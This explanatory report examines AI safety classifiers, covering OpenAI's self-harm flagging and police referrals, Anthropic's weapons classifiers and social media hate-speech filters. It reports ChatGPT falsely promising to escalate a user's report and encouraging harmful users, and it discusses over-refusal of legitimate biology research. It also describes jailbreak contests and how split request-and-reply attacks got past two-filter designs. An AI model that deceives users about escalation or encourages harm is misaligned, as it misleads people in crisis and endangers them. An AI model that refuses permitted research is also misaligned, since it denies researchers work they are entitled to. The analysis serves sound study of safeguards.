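The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could make ChatGPT's replies to someone needlessly cautious in later conversations, though OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes.

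### The reviewers' workload

OpenAI's reports on these updates don't include the recall or false positive rate of the classifiers that flag users, but OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. An example with assumed error rates shows how many false positives there might be.

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Out of a million messages, 500 contain such signs, and the classifier flags 450 of them. It also flags 9,995 messages that don't contain them. Precision is 450 ÷ 10,445, or about 4.3%, so a reviewer would read about 23 flagged messages to find each correctly flagged one. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.045%.

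OpenAI refers to hundreds of millions of safe interactions every day. At the assumed error rates, every 100 million messages would produce just over a million flags. A reviewer spending one minute per flag could read 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the company would need about 2,200 reviewers each day for every 100 million daily messages. The actual team seems to be far smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with millions of messages.

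OpenAI could reduce the queue by reviewing accounts instead of single messages, since one person in crisis may send dozens of messages that deserve a flag. But false flags would also add up by account. If errors were independent, a person who sent 50 harmless messages in a week would have a 39% chance of at least one. A workable rule would have to require several flags or a very high score. Even then, it would probably still select crime novelists, nurses and people grieving for someone who died by suicide.

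Human review can greatly improve precision. If reviewers confirmed 80% of the correct flags in the example and 5% of the false ones, they would forward 360 correct cases and 500 mistaken ones per million messages, a precision of 42%. That might be good enough for a message to a parent, but it would be alarming for a report to the police. A "correct" flag here means only that the message contained signs of suicidal thoughts, and most people who have such thoughts do not attempt suicide.

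ChatGPT can show a helpline message after every flag because no one has to review it first. This is a good reason to have it respond to weak signals automatically and leave only the strongest to human reviewers. However, the person who most needs help may have already seen the message many times and ignored it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarizes their complaint. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him to depend on it, discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt and helped him plan his death.

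According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. The classifier scored 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. His parents say ChatGPT continued to engage with him throughout. On the day he died, Adam uploaded a photograph that OpenAI's moderation software scored at 0% for self-harm risk.

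The score for the photograph was a classifier error, but the software had already detected the danger many times. Even a 90% threshold would have produced 23 flags, but there was no person to receive them. OpenAI had not yet introduced parental controls, and when it described its safeguards that August, it mentioned human review only for threats to others.

The pattern is much easier to see in one person's record after a death than to find among millions of users beforehand. A rule that sent every account with 23 high-scoring messages to a reviewer would have flagged Adam's account, but it might also have flagged thousands of others. Outsiders can't judge whether such a rule would be practical unless OpenAI publishes how many accounts reach that level.

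OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its reply to the court, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

Both sides' numbers could be accurate. The hundred times ChatGPT referred Adam to help show that this safeguard was working as OpenAI had designed it, but his death suggests that repeated referrals were not enough for him. Neither number shows whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had ended the conversations or OpenAI had alerted his parents.

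The complaint's account remains an allegation. Many other families have since sued, and by December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the hearings as a test of whether the law can hold an AI developer responsible for such harm.

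ChatGPT can also mislead users about whether anyone will read their messages. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot had persuaded that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realized what had happened and asked to report it, ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI, which Adler calls a false promise. He also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages to Brooks.

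ChatGPT's parental alerts, which were supposed to involve a responsible adult, do not seem to work reliably. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teenage version of ChatGPT and found that its protections did not work as promised. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported the failure of the alerts the same month. Even a reliable alert would reach only parents who had linked their accounts.

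### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O’Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

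The attacker also had a second account. OpenAI has software that looks for banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

In this case, OpenAI detected the activity, reviewed it and banned the account. The ban would have counted as a success in a report that tallied banned accounts, but the attacker was able to keep using ChatGPT through another account. This is the simplest form of displacement, since the attacker did not have to change products.

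A referral to police might have prevented the shooting, but that is far from certain. The attack came about eight months after the ban, and police might have visited, found no grounds for an arrest and closed the file. The best argument for a referral is that police might also have found other warning signs that OpenAI could not see.

The lawsuits dispute the company's explanation. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled staff who had recommended alerting the police. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia is also suing the company in California for not warning police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). If the allegations are true, the reviewers judged the risk correctly but managers overruled them, which neither better classifiers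 nor better-trained reviewers would have fixed.

The chatbot's replies may have been another failure. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes ChatGPT as writing "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it."

### Police referrals since the shooting

OpenAI has broadened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to have mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts help reviewers with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. She also promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve how it detects returning users and regularly review its classifiers' thresholds.

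Some of these changes came before the shooting. In a letter dated about two weeks after it, O'Leary said OpenAI had begun refining the criteria "several months ago". The letter does not mention any attempt to apply the new criteria to accounts the company had already banned. Rechecking those accounts would have been a limited task, since reviewers had already identified them.

It is easier to say in hindsight that a rule would have caught a known attacker than to estimate how many other people it would report. The only relevant figure OpenAI has released is its total of more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges.

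Like Anthropic's count of banned accounts, this total is a poor measure of how much abuse there is. The criteria have become looser, so a rise since 2025 would not be surprising.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. If the accusation is true, the referral may well have saved the boy's life. But the man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he must have been detained around 20 June, which means the referral came before the quarter whose total it was meant to illustrate.

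OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and is to cover the second half of 2026. The reports are supposed to cover how effective the safeguards are, but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to reporting particular figures, such as referrals by country or the number of banned accounts.

OpenAI has also announced safeguards that act before a referral. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

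Under another new rule, ChatGPT will give every user less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. The rule does not depend on detecting dangerous people, so attackers cannot get around it by hiding their intentions. But it also restricts historians and journalists, and it may have little effect on an attacker who can find the same details elsewhere online.

### The costs of wider referral

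People tell ChatGPT things they might not tell a friend. One former member of the review team told the Pulitzer Center that the job felt like reading people's diaries. Under wider criteria, reviewers read more of these conversations and the police receive more of them, including some from people who were venting anger or writing fiction.

Police usually ask a company for a user's data, but in a referral, OpenAI contacts them before they have asked about the person. When a government requests a user's data, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. The company made at least seven times as many referrals in the next three months.

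In the Brazilian case, the man spent 54 days in custody after the referral, and on his release he had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal, because a violent statement may look different if the chatbot had suggested a story or had encouraged the user for weeks.

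No published figure shows how many of the 200 or more referrals concerned people who posed no threat. If a quarter of them did, police would have investigated about 50 people needlessly in three months. That may be acceptable if the referrals stopped one massacre, but the public cannot judge this without knowing how many referrals were needless and how many massacres were prevented.

Wider reporting could also discourage people from asking for help. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may not mention them to a chatbot if doing so could bring the police, or may switch to one that doesn't report users. This is the main argument for keeping suicide cases away from the police and involving a parent or a trusted contact instead. But involving a parent is not always safe, because some teenagers are in distress over what happens at home.

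### Suicide and violence rates among users

OpenAI's report on the October 2025 update and its safety reports of April and May 2026 give no rates of suicide or violence among users. The company would have trouble measuring these rates because it can see that someone has stopped using ChatGPT, but not whether that person has died, recovered or moved to another chatbot. Linking accounts to death records would require an outside body and strict privacy rules.

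Even with perfect records, a trial would have to be enormous to detect an effect on suicides. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users die by suicide each year, and that OpenAI gives improved replies to half of 100 million users for three months. About 1,250 people in the other half would die by suicide in that time. Chance alone could produce a difference of 100 deaths between the halves, so the trial could reliably detect only a reduction of more than about 8%. If one in five of the people who died had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, the improved replies would have to prevent about 40% of the deaths in that group to reduce the total by 8%.

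Such a trial would also deny 50 million people a safeguard that the company believes in. A gradual release would be easier to defend because some users always receive an update before others, but a gap of a few days would be far too short to measure an effect on deaths. Researchers could instead measure whether people contacted a helpline or told someone they trusted. Those outcomes are much more common than suicide and more closely related to it than a grade for the chatbot's reply.

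Mass shootings are too rare for a trial of this kind to measure. For violence, it would be more practical to follow up each referral and record whether the police found a weapon, a victim in danger or nothing. This would show how often OpenAI's warnings were justified, although some of the plots OpenAI uncovered might never have led to an attack.

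## Claude's classifiers against help with biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic runs classifiers on its chatbot Claude to stop people from getting help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the company's tests, an early version cut the success rate of attempts to trick Claude from 86% to 4.4%, and a later one flagged only about one in 2,000 ordinary requests. Attacks with these weapons are too rare for any trial to detect whether the classifiers reduce them, whereas a huge trial could in principle detect an effect on suicides among chatbot users. The case for the classifiers therefore depends on an argument about what an attacker could do without them.

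### Written rules and two filters

Claude is trained to refuse requests for help with weapons, but people can sometimes get around this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a second layer of defence against universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Universal jailbreaks matter most because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one needs reliable, detailed help with most of those steps.

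The team starts by writing a "constitution", a plain-English list of what Claude may help with, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what it may not, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes allowed and forbidden questions and answers. Software translates and paraphrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The team adds a pool of harmless requests and trains two classifiers on the result. If a new threat appears, the team can change the rules and generate new examples instead of waiting to find real ones.

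The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads Claude's reply as Claude writes it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system cuts off the reply.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first built a prototype and invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. A universal jailbreak had to make Claude answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and none of the 113 reports they submitted described one that did. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

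One report seemed to succeed until the team found that they had installed the classifier incorrectly, which let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

The best-known figures are for a later version, which Anthropic tested with software-generated attacks. According to its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of these attacks worked on Claude with only its ordinary safety training, and 4.4% worked with the classifiers on. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

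This version covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the same methods to the full range of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The 0.38-point increase is also imprecise. It amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

The 86% also doesn't measure how often human attackers succeed, because the team kept only attacks that worked on a model with no safety training. In a random sample of the human testers' prompts, about 14% got a harmful answer from Claude with its ordinary training, and 0.5% did with the prototype's classifiers.

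In February 2025 Anthropic opened the later version to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people eventually did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them.

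### The 2026 successor

Later testing showed that two separate filters could miss attacks in which the request and the reply each looked harmless and were dangerous only when read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply alongside the request.

This was more robust but took 50% more compute, so the team added a first stage, called a linear probe, to reduce the computation needed. The probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful by calculating a weighted sum of internal numbers that Claude produces as it writes. This adds almost no computation because Claude has already produced the numbers. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

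The table shows Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
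| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system without probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to computing, which is clearly less than the older design added. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025. In the new comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so on that basis refusals fell by about a third.

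The gain in robustness is less certain because it depends on a single discovered weakness. If the final system had been as weak as the older design, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, but needed considerable effort and automated tools.

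### Open classifiers on unfamiliar material

Outsiders cannot examine Anthropic's classifiers directly, but they can test open ones, whose results vary greatly with the test data. *When Benchmarks Lie* describes linear probes trained to recognize malicious prompts from 18 datasets. Developers usually split each dataset into training and test parts, so the test prompts resemble the training ones. The researchers instead left out each dataset in turn, trained on the others, and tested on the one left out. The usual method overstated AUC by 8.4 percentage points, and it overstated accuracy on single datasets by 1 to 25 points. The probes had partly learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Of the features they relied on most, 28% were shortcuts of this kind.

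Anthropic took a weaker version of this precaution. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probe designs, they used attacks only from testers whose work had not been used in training. But all the testers were in the same kind of programme, so a real attacker may differ from them more than they differ from one another.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 open classifiers on 79,331 prompts. Recall ranged from 84% for Qwen Guard to 16% for a model designed to detect hate speech, and larger models were not reliably better. Qwen Guard's lead depended on counting its "controversial" label as a flag. With that label counted, it also flagged about 46% of the safe prompts, and without it, its recall fell to 47%. The benchmark's eight categories of harm do not include weapons, and about 85% of the prompts came from a dataset on toxic language,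 so a high rank is weak evidence of how well a classifier works on biology.

*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, by the biology software company LatchBio, tested six open classifiers on 33 disguised biological threats and 40 routine research tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but also flagged 55% of the routine tasks. Nemotron flagged 12% of the routine tasks but caught only 9% of the threats. Mistral's Shieldstral had an AUC of 0.41, which means it tended to rate routine tasks as more dangerous than the threats.

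The classifiers seem to have reacted to alarming words. Five of the six flagged a project on malaria control, and most flagged a diagnostic test for Ebola. Llama Guard 4 applied its category covering biological weapons 34 times to legitimate research and only three times to threats. It flagged most of the threats as "Code Interpreter Abuse", perhaps because they contained files of genetic data.

Most of these classifiers were not designed for biology, and the test had only 73 tasks. Still, LatchBio reports that in an earlier test the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI also tended to refuse routine science more often than risky requests. That result is more relevant to Claude, although it cannot separate the effect of a classifier from the effect of Claude's own training. The threats were also disguised as ordinary work, which is probably how a competent attacker would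 present them.

### Eleven months with the classifiers off

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a gap in the classifiers' coverage that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

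A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping, so nobody could review flagged exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many without checks that would stop someone seeking a known weapon. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

The company later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere, according to a news item on the trading site Webull.

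The jailbreak tests could not have revealed this gap, since they measured how well the classifiers worked when they were on. Apparently none of the 50,000 people who used Claude without the classifiers misused it, but this is weak evidence about whether the classifiers prevent harm. Even if one person in a million wanted to build a biological or chemical weapon, there would be a 95% chance of finding none among 50,000.

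### What ten years without an attack would show

Statisticians have a shortcut for working out how much to conclude from an absence of events. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no events is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

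When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n trials with no events, the 95% upper bound p on the rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

Suppose Anthropic keeps its classifiers on for ten years, and nobody carries out a biological attack with Claude's help in that time. If each year counts as one trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the yearly risk is 26%. Ten years without classifiers and without an attack would give the same bound, even if the classifiers made a large difference to the risk.

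If the risk of an attack were 2% a year without the classifiers and 0.2% with them, the classifiers would prevent nine attacks in ten. The probability of ten years without an attack would then be 82% without classifiers and 98% with them. Someone who initially gave equal odds to the classifiers reducing the risk this much and having no effect would be only 55% confident that they work after ten years without an attack. The evidence would reach 20 to 1 in their favor only after about 165 years without an attack.

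The classifiers' effect is even harder to measure than this calculation suggests. The risk changes with every new model, so different years can't be treated as repeated trials, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Claude had no classifiers. An attack would not settle the question either. Investigators might never learn whether the attacker had used a chatbot, and one attack in ten years could occur whether or not the classifiers reduce the risk.

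### Whether Claude would help a novice

Because the harm rate can't be measured, the case for the classifiers depends on three claims: that Claude would give a novice real help towards a weapon if the classifiers were off, that the classifiers remove most of that help, and that the attacker has no equally good source elsewhere. Someone who is 80% confident in each claim, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% confident in all three.

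The best evidence on whether Claude would help someone acquire biological or chemical weapons comes from controlled studies that compare how well novices do when some can use the model and others have only the internet. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes trials of this general kind on acquiring biological weapons, along with tests by experts. Anthropic could not rule out that the model crossed its threshold for dangerous help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

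Anthropic's later models are more capable. Its *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, and Mythos has looser restrictions for users Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

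For safety and legal reasons, a trial must stop well short of making a weapon. Participants can write a plan or practise harmless laboratory techniques, but someone without laboratory experience may fail to carry out even a good plan, so trials may overstate the help a novice would get. They may also understate it, because a determined attacker could spend months on the project and repeatedly ask Claude for help. Anthropic has a commercial reason to conclude that its models are safe, which makes its finding of dangerous capability more credible.

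### How much help the classifiers remove

Sharma and colleagues use jailbreak results to estimate roughly how much help the classifiers deny an attacker. They consider a process with many steps and assume, based on their most successful tester, that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If only detailed answers are useful, the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, for a ten-step process and about 0.004% for a twenty-step process.

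This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a trick that works on one question often works on the next. In the extreme case, where a trick works on either every step or none, the chance of success stays at 60% however long the process is. The attacker can also retry a failed step, or may already know how to do it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected in 2025 that Anthropic's contest rewarded only universal jailbreaks, when a partial one would also reveal a worrying gap. The criticism is fair because someone stuck on one step may need only one answer.

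A successful jailbreak can make Claude's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attack methods on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly, but only 49% with one method and 32% with the other. An expert might spot the extra errors, but a novice probably would not. The team warns that other attacks may reduce accuracy less.

Data on blocked requests could also provide evidence. If the final system blocks 0.05% of exchanges, it blocks 500 in every million. Even if ten of the million were real attempts to get help with a weapon and the system caught them all, only 2% of its blocks would be correct, so investigators have to examine the accounts behind the blocked requests to find the real attempts.

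Anthropic has begun to publish the results of such investigations. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases of biological misuse. According to the radio station WDBO, one case involved a request for help making a virus more harmful. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes the company as saying that no AI developer had publicly shared evidence of this kind before.

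These cases suggest that some people try to use Claude for dangerous biology. But CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) describes the users as scientists, whereas the argument for the classifiers is mostly about novices. A scientist needs less help and can check the answers, so a few useful replies may be enough. The cases also provide no evidence about people whom Anthropic did not notice.

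Across all the kinds of misuse in Anthropic's report, only one case involved a Fable or Mythos model. The stricter safeguards on these models may have discouraged misuse, but the models were also available for only part of the period.

### Whether attackers have another source

Blocking Claude achieves little if the attacker can get the same help from a textbook, a colleague or another chatbot. The most serious alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer cannot monitor its use, and users can switch off any classifier, however good, or retrain the model to stop refusing.

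Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) claims that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Even if this is true now, it can remain true only while Claude is well ahead of the models people can download. If an open model reached Fable 5's level in biology a year later, the classifiers would have delayed anyone able to run that model by a year. The delay could be valuable if laboratories and governments used it to improve vaccines or the screening of DNA orders.

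To check the claim, researchers would have to give the same dangerous tasks to Claude without its classifiers and to the best open models. A general ranking of chatbots is not enough, because a model can be months behind overall and still give enough information about one pathogen to be dangerous. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison whenever a strong open model came out.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes Anthropic's decision to assess both its absolute risk and its marginal risk, meaning the risk that Claude adds to a world with other AI developers. Only the marginal risk can justify the classifiers, but one company's safeguards reduce that risk more when its rivals have safeguards too. If three companies offered equally dangerous models, each could correctly claim that removing its own safeguards would add little risk, and all three might then remove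 them.

Classifiers may slow down state weapons programmes but are unlikely to stop them, because governments with such programmes already employ experts and can run open models at any scale. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably maintain offensive biological or chemical programmes.

### What legitimate researchers lose

An overall refusal rate of 0.05% can mean a much higher rate for people who work in or study the relevant sciences, because they receive most of the refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry questions. If one user in 200 were a biologist, biologists used Claude as much as anyone else, and they received all the refusals, an average of 0.05% would mean refusing 10% of their requests.

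Anthropic accepted a much higher rate of false alarms with Fable 5, which it launched in 2026 with almost all biology blocked. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so users still got an answer. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%, mainly for questions about health, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

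Much good research looks dangerous. Scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and those who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril started from a toxic component of snake venom. No classifier can reliably tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question, because they may differ only in what they intend to do with the answer.

Anthropic's solution is to check the person as well as the request. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos. This helps established laboratories more than independent researchers or small teams in poorer countries, who may find it harder to prove who they are. It also makes safety depend partly on the vetting, which was a weak point among the contractors.

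### Deploying without outcome data

The argument for using such classifiers anyway is that they could prevent enormous harm while requiring only about 1% more computing and causing a small number of refusals. If an attack would kill 10,000 people and the classifiers reduced its yearly probability from 0.2% to 0.1%, they would save ten lives a year on average. Attack rates could not prove that the classifiers work until centuries had passed or a catastrophe had occurred.

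Anthropic also argues that without its broad launch filter, it would have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it developed a more precise one. Even a filter that blocked almost all biology therefore gave most users more than a delay would have. But this argument weakens with time, because a biologist who still can't use the model months later has gained nothing from its early release.

The calculation of lives saved is also seriously flawed because nobody can observe the numbers in it. With a large enough imagined death toll, it could justify permanently blocking all help with biology. It leaves out the patients who would benefit from faster drug development, and the delays they suffer are nearly as hard to observe as the attacks that never happen.

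Each tightening of the classifier is better judged by what it adds. Blocking detailed instructions for a known weapon hinders researchers little and removes help that only an attacker is likely to need. Blocking all of virology hinders researchers a great deal, and the extra protection depends on whether an attacker could get the same answers elsewhere. The narrow block is therefore easy to defend without outcome data, but the broad one needs regular evidence that open models are still behind. Once they catch up, attackers can switch to them, while virologists who rely on Claude will still be refused.

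## Hate speech and abuse classifiers on social media

People post abuse on social media every day, whereas biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure a change in their frequency. Platforms can estimate how much abuse users see, and researchers can check whether offline violence changes too. In 2021 Facebook reported that its software had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed. Earlier that year, some of its employees had estimated that the posts its systems removed accounted for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. The figures are compatible because the first excludes hate speech that stays up.

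Two studies give better evidence of the effects of removal. One found that people whose comments Facebook deleted broke its rules less often afterwards. The other found that a German law on removing hate speech slightly reduced attacks on refugees. However, that law relies on user reports rather than classifiers.

### The proactive rate and prevalence

Platforms publish two main figures about hate speech. Prevalence is the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content, and the proactive rate is the share of removed content that software found before any user reported it.

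A platform can have a high proactive rate while leaving most hate speech up. Suppose people post 10,000 hateful comments in a day. Software finds and removes 380 of them, and moderators remove another 20 after users report them. The proactive rate is 380 ÷ 400, or 95%, but 9,600 comments (96%) are still online. If the platform made reporting harder and user reports led to only 10 removals, the proactive rate would rise to 97.4%, even though 10 more hateful comments stayed up.

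Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which reproduces part of a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, describes leaked Facebook documents. According to the documents, around 2019 the company cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, making its software look more successful than it was.

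A proactive rate can also be misleading when it combines different kinds of content. YouTube removed 894 million comments between July and September 2023, and its software was the first to flag 99.5% of them. But 84.5% of the removed comments were spam or scams, and only 1.1%, about 9.8 million, were hateful or abusive. People were the first to flag the other 4.5 million or so. If all of those were hateful or abusive, the software was the first to flag only a little over half of the hateful or abusive comments that YouTube removed.

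Prevalence includes hate speech that the software missed, but measuring it takes a very large sample because so few views are of hate speech. If the true figure is 0.05% of views, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about 50 views of hate speech, but chance could easily make that 36 or 64. Reviewers would have to label about 770,000 views to be reasonably sure that their estimate was within 10% of the true value.

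Average prevalence also doesn't show how unevenly abuse is spread. At a prevalence of 0.05%, someone who sees 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days, but a politician or a member of a targeted minority might see it daily.

### Facebook's and YouTube's figures

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was 23.6% when the company began publishing it. AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled* reports that the rate reached 88.8% in early 2020 and 95% in the following quarter. In that quarter, the rate on Instagram, which Facebook owns, rose from 44.5% to 84.2%, and removals of hateful posts rose from about 808,000 to 3.3 million. The company attributed the increase mainly to better software, not to more hate speech.

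Facebook's vice-president of integrity wrote *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) in response to the leaks. It reported a proactive rate of over 97% and a hate speech prevalence of 0.05%, down by almost half in three quarters. Rosen acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that the company should be judged by prevalence.

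The leaked estimates were much less favorable. In 2019 a senior engineer calculated that the posts Facebook's automated systems removed had generated 2% of the views of hate speech, and doubted that the figure could rise above 10–20% in the short to medium term. In March 2021 another team estimated the share at 3% to 5%, and at 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. These are shares of views rather than posts, and a post that software removes immediately gets few views. If the employees counted only views received before removal, their percentages understate the software's effect.

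The estimates are low partly because Facebook set a high threshold for automatic removal. Rosen explains that the company did this to avoid deleting posts by people describing or condemning the hate they had experienced. When the software's classification was less certain, Facebook showed the post to fewer people or sent it to a reviewer.

Removal alone therefore probably doesn't explain why prevalence fell. If removals prevented 5% of the views hate speech would otherwise have received, prevalence without them would have been about 0.053% instead of 0.05%, still well below the nearly 0.1% recorded three quarters earlier. Rosen credits AI with a significant portion of the drop, but that AI includes software that limits how far suspicious posts spread and stops recommending groups that often break the rules. People may also have posted less hate speech after the 2020 US election.

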